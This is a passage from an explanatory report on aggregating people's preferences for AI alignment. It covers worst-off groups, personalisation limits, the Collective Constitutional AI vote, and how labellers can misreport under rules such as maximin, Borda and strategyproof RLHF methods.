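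Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using one simulated comparison per person. They evaluated six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, coffee expertise or working from home. They repeated the test with six answers to why the sky is blue, rated by a language model playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

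| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning achieved a higher average rating than random choice, but it lowered ratings in several groups, and its worst-served group did worse than under random choice. This is evidence that a good average can hide losses. However, the new method's advantage over random choice in this test was small, and the researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data.

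Distortion compares a group with the best it could have had, so, like regret, it doesn't show which group is worst off.

### When personalisation can't remove the conflict

Giving users different answers removes the conflict between their preferences when the request is private, the assistant can tell what the person needs, and the answer affects nobody else. Someone who likes short explanations loses nothing if another user gets long ones. Many disagreements about tone, length and level of detail are like this, and it is hard to justify making everyone accept the same compromise on them.

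The nurses and the parents from the start of this report are a harder case because the chatbot cannot identify who is typing. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if developers' information about users reveals nothing about their preferences, personalisation can't improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single lottery. Asking users for more information may help, but people who need help with a disability or a debt may not want to disclose it, and others may lie.

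Personalisation also fails when people must share one outcome. A town can't have a different speed limit for each resident, and a group that asks for a joint statement needs one text. If the four policies were ways of running a hospital's only appointment system, Z could not have C while X had A.

Effects on third parties are easier to overlook because the conversation may look private. Each passenger in a self-driving car could choose a driving style, but other people would still breathe the exhaust. One personalised assistant might perfectly serve a landlord by helping to evict a tenant, while another perfectly serves the tenant by helping to resist. Whether the tenant keeps the home depends on both assistants, and matching each user's preferences doesn't settle how much help either side should get.

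Even private answers can cause trouble over time. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It can also entrench low expectations. For example, a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant will not ask for a model that mentions it. Developers can limit personalisation to prevent this, but the limits apply to everyone, so people must agree on them or let somebody else decide.

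### Public votes on written principles

The public can make such shared decisions by writing and voting on rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, using Anthropic's method of training a model on a "constitution", a written list of principles. A language model uses the principles to choose between responses, and its choices replace many of the human comparisons in RLHF.

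The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

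Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. (The paper gives the groups' sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants it reports.) Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which for two groups is

share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

This works like Nash welfare with each group counted once, whatever its size. If 100% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.70. Another statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74 and ranks higher, although fewer people support it overall.

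The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so every principle needed at least about 72% support in each group. The smaller group could therefore block anything the larger one wanted, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates this protection when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If Polis had put X and Y in one group and Z in the other, a principle that described policy A would have scored 1 × 0 = 0.

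The objection is much stronger for minorities inside an opinion group. If 20 members of the larger group all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still score 0.97. The score also measures only agreement, so those 20 people count the same whether the principle would annoy them or endanger them.

A veto can also work against the worst-off. The researchers' starting examples included a statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Under this rule, just over 28% of one opinion group could block such a principle by not agreeing with it. However, a principle asking for responses accessible to people with disabilities did pass, which suggests that a small group can win broad support for a need that others recognise. Anthropic's constitution had no specific equivalent of that principle.

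### Results of the public constitution

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless.

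The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a stereotype test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. This is encouraging, but the test didn't measure whether disabled people found the model more useful. On political surveys, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every ideological group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often.

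Participants mostly agreed with one another, partly because they voted on principles one at a time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle how to weigh one principle against another and left this to the model. As with the Habermas Machine's statements, a vote on specific cases would give developers more information about what people want when principles conflict.

OpenAI ran an exercise closer to this in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible responses to contested prompts, then compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that participants largely agreed with the document. It drafted changes based on the disagreements, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The exercise gave the company specific objections but no rule for weighing them. A small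 group could get the document changed if OpenAI found its objection convincing, but it had no veto like the one the consensus score gave each opinion group.

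## People who misreport to get their way

The methods so far assume that people answer honestly, even if honest answers sometimes differ from what people want. Someone who knows how a developer combines answers may do better by lying. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Maximin is especially easy to exploit, because it gives the most influence to whoever appears worst off.

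### What each rule rewards

In the four-policy example, maximin picks C when everyone is honest. If group X divides its true utilities by 10 before reporting them, maximin picks A, X's favourite, as it did when we rescaled X's numbers earlier. If maximin is applied to individuals instead of groups, one member of X can do this alone, even among ten million users. Z can restore C by dividing its own numbers by 10, but X can then divide by 100.

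Other rules reward different lies. In the Borda example, 45 of 100 users share Z's ranking.

| Rule | Honest winner | False report | New winner | Z's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | C | X divides its numbers by 10 | A | falls from 4 to 1 |
| Average | A | Z multiplies its numbers by 10 | C | rises from 1 to 4 |
| Nash welfare | B | X subtracts 3.4 from its numbers | A | falls from 3 to 1 |
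| Borda | C | X and Y rank C last | A | falls from 4 to 1 |

Under the average, people gain by overstating how much they have at stake. Under Nash welfare, multiplying one's numbers has no effect, but X can claim to be closer to zero than it is, so that each point it loses looks like a larger share of what it has. Under the Borda rule, X and Y pretend to prefer D to C. This cuts C's score from 190 points to 135, below A's 165, and the lie works even if only 26 of the 55 tell it.

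Putting everyone on a 0-to-1 scale stops people from multiplying their numbers, but they can still exaggerate the faults of a compromise. On that scale, maximin picks B, which is worth 0.67 to Z. If Z reports 0.3 for B instead, maximin picks C.

People can also lie through plain comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example for MaxMin-RLHF with two labellers and two features, here called detail and formality. Response a scores 0.5 on both features, and response b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on formality. The first labeller values only detail, and the second values both features at half strength. So a is worth 0.5 to each labeller, and b is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. Maximin picks a. But if the first labeller answers as though they dislike formality as much as they like detail, a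 appears to be worth 0 to them, and maximin picks b.

One labeller who lies can also sharply reduce average welfare. Suppose ten labellers each get 0.1 units of welfare from one response and none from another, while an eleventh gets none from the first and 0.01 from the second. If the eleventh claims to get just over 1 unit from a feature that only the second response has and that nobody actually values, the second response wins and total welfare falls from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a case like this to show that a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all the welfare that the method of Zhong and colleagues would otherwise achieve.

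### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that no voting rule fully avoids this problem. Suppose a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, people may hold any ranking, and at least three options can win. Then either the same person's favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting.

Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must choose at random among simpler rules, each of which either depends on one person's ranking alone or can pick only between two fixed options.

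Learned reward models are also open to this kind of misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each response its own feature, so that a labeller's reward weights can express any ranking. A strategyproof way of training on those weights would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule. They conclude that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

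Suppose ten people are choosing among eleven films. Each person has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. The eleventh film is everyone's second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Letting a randomly chosen person decide gives everyone 0.1 on average, while the eleventh film gives everyone 0.99. The truthful rule is worse here, both for the worst-off person and on average.

The theorem does not show that lying is common, easy or helps the liar much. With the original ten users, nobody can gain by lying under the Borda rule, because X and Y already get A, and Z cannot give C enough points to win. When a reward model pools answers from thousands of annotators, one person's answers rarely change the outcome, and a liar would need to know roughly how others answered. Having many annotators gives less protection when a company controls many accounts or a campaign coordinates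 its members. It gives no protection under maximin for individuals, because a single person can set the minimum.

The theorem also assumes that people may hold any ranking. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, explains that strategyproof rules exist when preferences have more structure. If people disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, developers can use the median ideal length. Someone who wants 100 words when the median is 200 can't lower the median by asking for 10.

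### Taking the median of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate linear reward model to each labeller's comparisons using maximum-likelihood estimation (MLE) and puts a margin of error around the weights. It then takes the median of the labellers' weights for each feature and chooses the policy that scores best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

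Suppose five labellers give detail weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the labeller who gave 3 reports 300 instead. That labeller could move the median only by reporting less than 1, which would move it further from 3.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. By the paper's definition, a method is ε-strategyproof if no labeller can raise their own expected utility by more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others report. Here ε is roughly proportional to

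κ · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and κ is larger when those comparisons leave some possible policies poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons per labeller would halve the limit. If developers knew the reported weights exactly, lying would never pay. But they estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an error can change whether a feature seems good or bad.

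The guarantee also requires that a policy can change each feature independently, for example by adding detail without adding length. The best policy then pushes every feature as far as possible in the direction of the median. With exact weights and an odd number of labellers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

A majority vote does little for the worst-off. Suppose eight people in ten gain 1 from each unit of a feature and the other two lose 20. The average weight is −3.2, but the median is 1, so the method gives everyone as much of the feature as possible.

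This example also casts doubt on the paper's welfare guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss of average welfare by a constant times √(d/k) plus another term proportional to k · √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors and data coverage. The first term is meant to cover the gap between the median and the average. It shrinks as labellers are added, but adding labellers in the same proportions would leave the median at 1 and the average at −3.2. The bound therefore needs a further assumption, such as weights spread symmetrically around their average. The second term also requires a lot of data, because keeping it constant while doubling the number of labellers takes four times as many comparisons from each.

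### Voting on a policy's effects

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat alignment as a vote over what a policy does to people. They also assume linear rewards. For each request, the model chooses between two responses whose features differ by α, and picks the first with probability q. The policy's impact is the average over all requests of

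(q − ½) · α

To find a person's welfare, we multiply each part of the impact by the weight that person gives the corresponding feature, then add the results. A model that chose by tossing a coin would give the person a welfare of zero. Each person does equally well under any two policies with the same impact, so people only have to agree on an impact.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it in effect gives each person a menu of impacts that depends only on other people's reports, and selects an impact that is everyone's favourite from their own menu. This describes all truthful mechanisms but doesn't list them explicitly, which is a long-standing open problem.

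The paper identifies one large family of rules, called voting by issues. People vote on each request separately, and switching a vote to a response can never make that response less likely. Only which response a person votes for counts, not how strongly they prefer it, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The family includes majority voting on each request and the paper's main case, random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen person. A single model can reproduce everyone's expected welfare, at least approximately, by choosing responses with suitable probabilities, so developers don't need a separate model for each person.

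Random dictatorship doesn't account for need, so Z gets 1.6 on average in the four-policy example, compared with 4 under maximin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of average welfare has no limit in the worst case, where a few people care very strongly and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. Voting on each request separately also doesn't capture the concern for fairness across cases that Flanigan and Si studied, because someone who wants X and Z to take turns has no fixed vote on either request.

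The researchers compared several rules on existing data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship fell only somewhat short of the best average welfare, because none of the datasets had the extreme pattern in the proof. But under random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the utilitarian rule, some of the 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses did worse than they would have with a model that chose at random.

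Adding a welfare floor removed losses below the chosen level but lowered the average somewhat. The floor depends on reported utilities, so people can exploit it. With a floor of 3 in the four-policy example, Z can get C chosen instead of B by reporting 2.9 for B instead of 3. X has less power than under maximin, because X's lies cannot make A meet the floor while Z honestly reports 1 for it. X could still claim that no policy meets the floor, so the rule for that case must not reward the claim.

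The paper also identifies a conflict between truthfulness and measuring how much people have at stake. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a reward gap of 1 who answers honestly chooses the better response 73% of the time. In the paper's model of pooled RLHF, that person gains by choosing it every time. If everybody did so, nobody could exaggerate further, so the training would be strategyproof. But the answers would no longer show who cares most, which developers need to know to protect a minority with a lot to lose. The response-time method described earlier has a similar weakness, since people could answer quickly to make a mild preference look strong.

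### Limiting how far a group can pull the result

Developers could accept some misreporting and limit its effect. Kim and colleagues do this with their proportional method, which gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest win rate. If a group makes up a share w of the population, and its favourite's lowest win rate is u when everyone is honest, the group cannot raise its favourite's probability above

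u / (u + 1 − w)

This is never more than (1 + w)/2. That general limit is loose, since it would let a group of 1% reach 50.5%, but the exact formula is often much tighter. In the four-policy example, Z can raise C from 17% to at most 20%. X and Y can raise A from 67% to 80% by pretending to prefer C to B, which eliminates B and lowers Z's average utility from 1.8 to 1.6.

Neither the Borda rule nor maximal lotteries has a limit of this kind. In simulations with film rankings, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 under a version of the proportional method. The proportional method therefore protects the worst-off from being crowded out by people who misreport, but it doesn't give their preferences extra weight because they are in greater need.

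### Paying for honest answers

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes methods based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which charge each participant for the loss their report causes others. These mechanisms measure stakes in money, so poor people may be unable to bid much for something they badly need.

The survey also describes payments for subjective answers that nobody can check. Output-agreement methods pay people when their answers match. If 80% of labellers prefer A, a member of Z paid for matching a random labeller earns, on average, four times as much by pretending to prefer A. Bayesian truth serum is fairer to minorities because it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

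*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give workers more influence or pay over time if they report honestly than if they misreport. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Hao and Duan, that gradually identifies the most accurate labeller. That method suits questions with a correct answer. When X and Z want different things, there is no neutral standard of accuracy, and judging labellers by the majority's answers would reduce Z's influence.

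### Evidence of need other than self-report

Developers can remove much of the incentive to look poor by not relying on people's own accounts of how badly off they are. Liver transplants provide a precedent. Until 2002, a patient's priority in the United States depended partly on whether they were in intensive care. The economist Jason Snyder found that transplant candidates spent less time in intensive care after a score based on blood tests replaced that criterion, which suggests some hospitals had been making patients look sicker.

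For a chatbot, developers could measure whether students who qualify for a grant apply for it, or how often medical answers contain errors in each language. Maximin needs only the order of people's welfare levels. If records show that X is better off than Z under C, X cannot be counted as the worst-off group by dividing its numbers by 10. Developers can then use private comparisons to learn what Z wants, as in the earlier proposal for correcting the reports of people who are used to having little.

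They could also verify that people belong to a disadvantaged group, for example through income records, and fix that group's extra weight before collecting answers. Nobody could then increase their weight by complaining more. But members could still exaggerate their preferences, and the extra weight would go to comfortable members of the group as well as those in need.

Measurements can be falsified too. In 2012, investigations found that doctors at several German transplant centres had falsified patient data to move people up the waiting list, in some cases by reporting dialysis that had not taken place. Audits can also exclude the people they should protect, since someone without a fixed address may lack documents, and someone with a stigmatised illness may not want to disclose it. Records also cover only how Z fares under the current policy, so developers would need a trial or a prediction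 to know how Z would fare under C.

### How much misreporting researchers have observed

The RLHF research discussed here models strategic misreporting rather than observing it. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed their examples, Kim and colleagues simulated manipulation of real film rankings, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved theorems and analysed choices people had made for other studies. The contradictory ratings Ghafouri and colleagues found are not good evidence of strategy either, because someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 is unlikely to be pursuing a goal.

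Paid labellers often have little stake in how a model behaves and may not know how developers combine their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that labellers become strategic once they understand the rule for combining answers. Some users of the Tay chatbot worked together to steer what it learned from them, but they did it by flooding it with messages, not by misstating their preferences.

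Welfare programmes provide better evidence, because a claim of need there can bring money. César Martinelli and Susan Parker compared what applicants to a Mexican anti-poverty programme said they owned with what officials found on home visits. Many applicants had left out possessions. Others claimed basic amenities they did not have, apparently from embarrassment, so relying on self-reports can also hide the need of people too embarrassed to admit it. In Colombia, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials learned the formula for a poverty score, suspiciously many households began to score just below the cut-off for benefits.

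These programmes offered larger and more direct rewards than most chatbots offer for feedback, so their rates of misreporting may not apply to chatbot feedback. Developers could measure the problem by telling a random half of participants that low satisfaction scores will give them more influence over the model. If that half reported lower satisfaction than the other half despite having the same measured outcomes, the difference would estimate how much people exaggerate.
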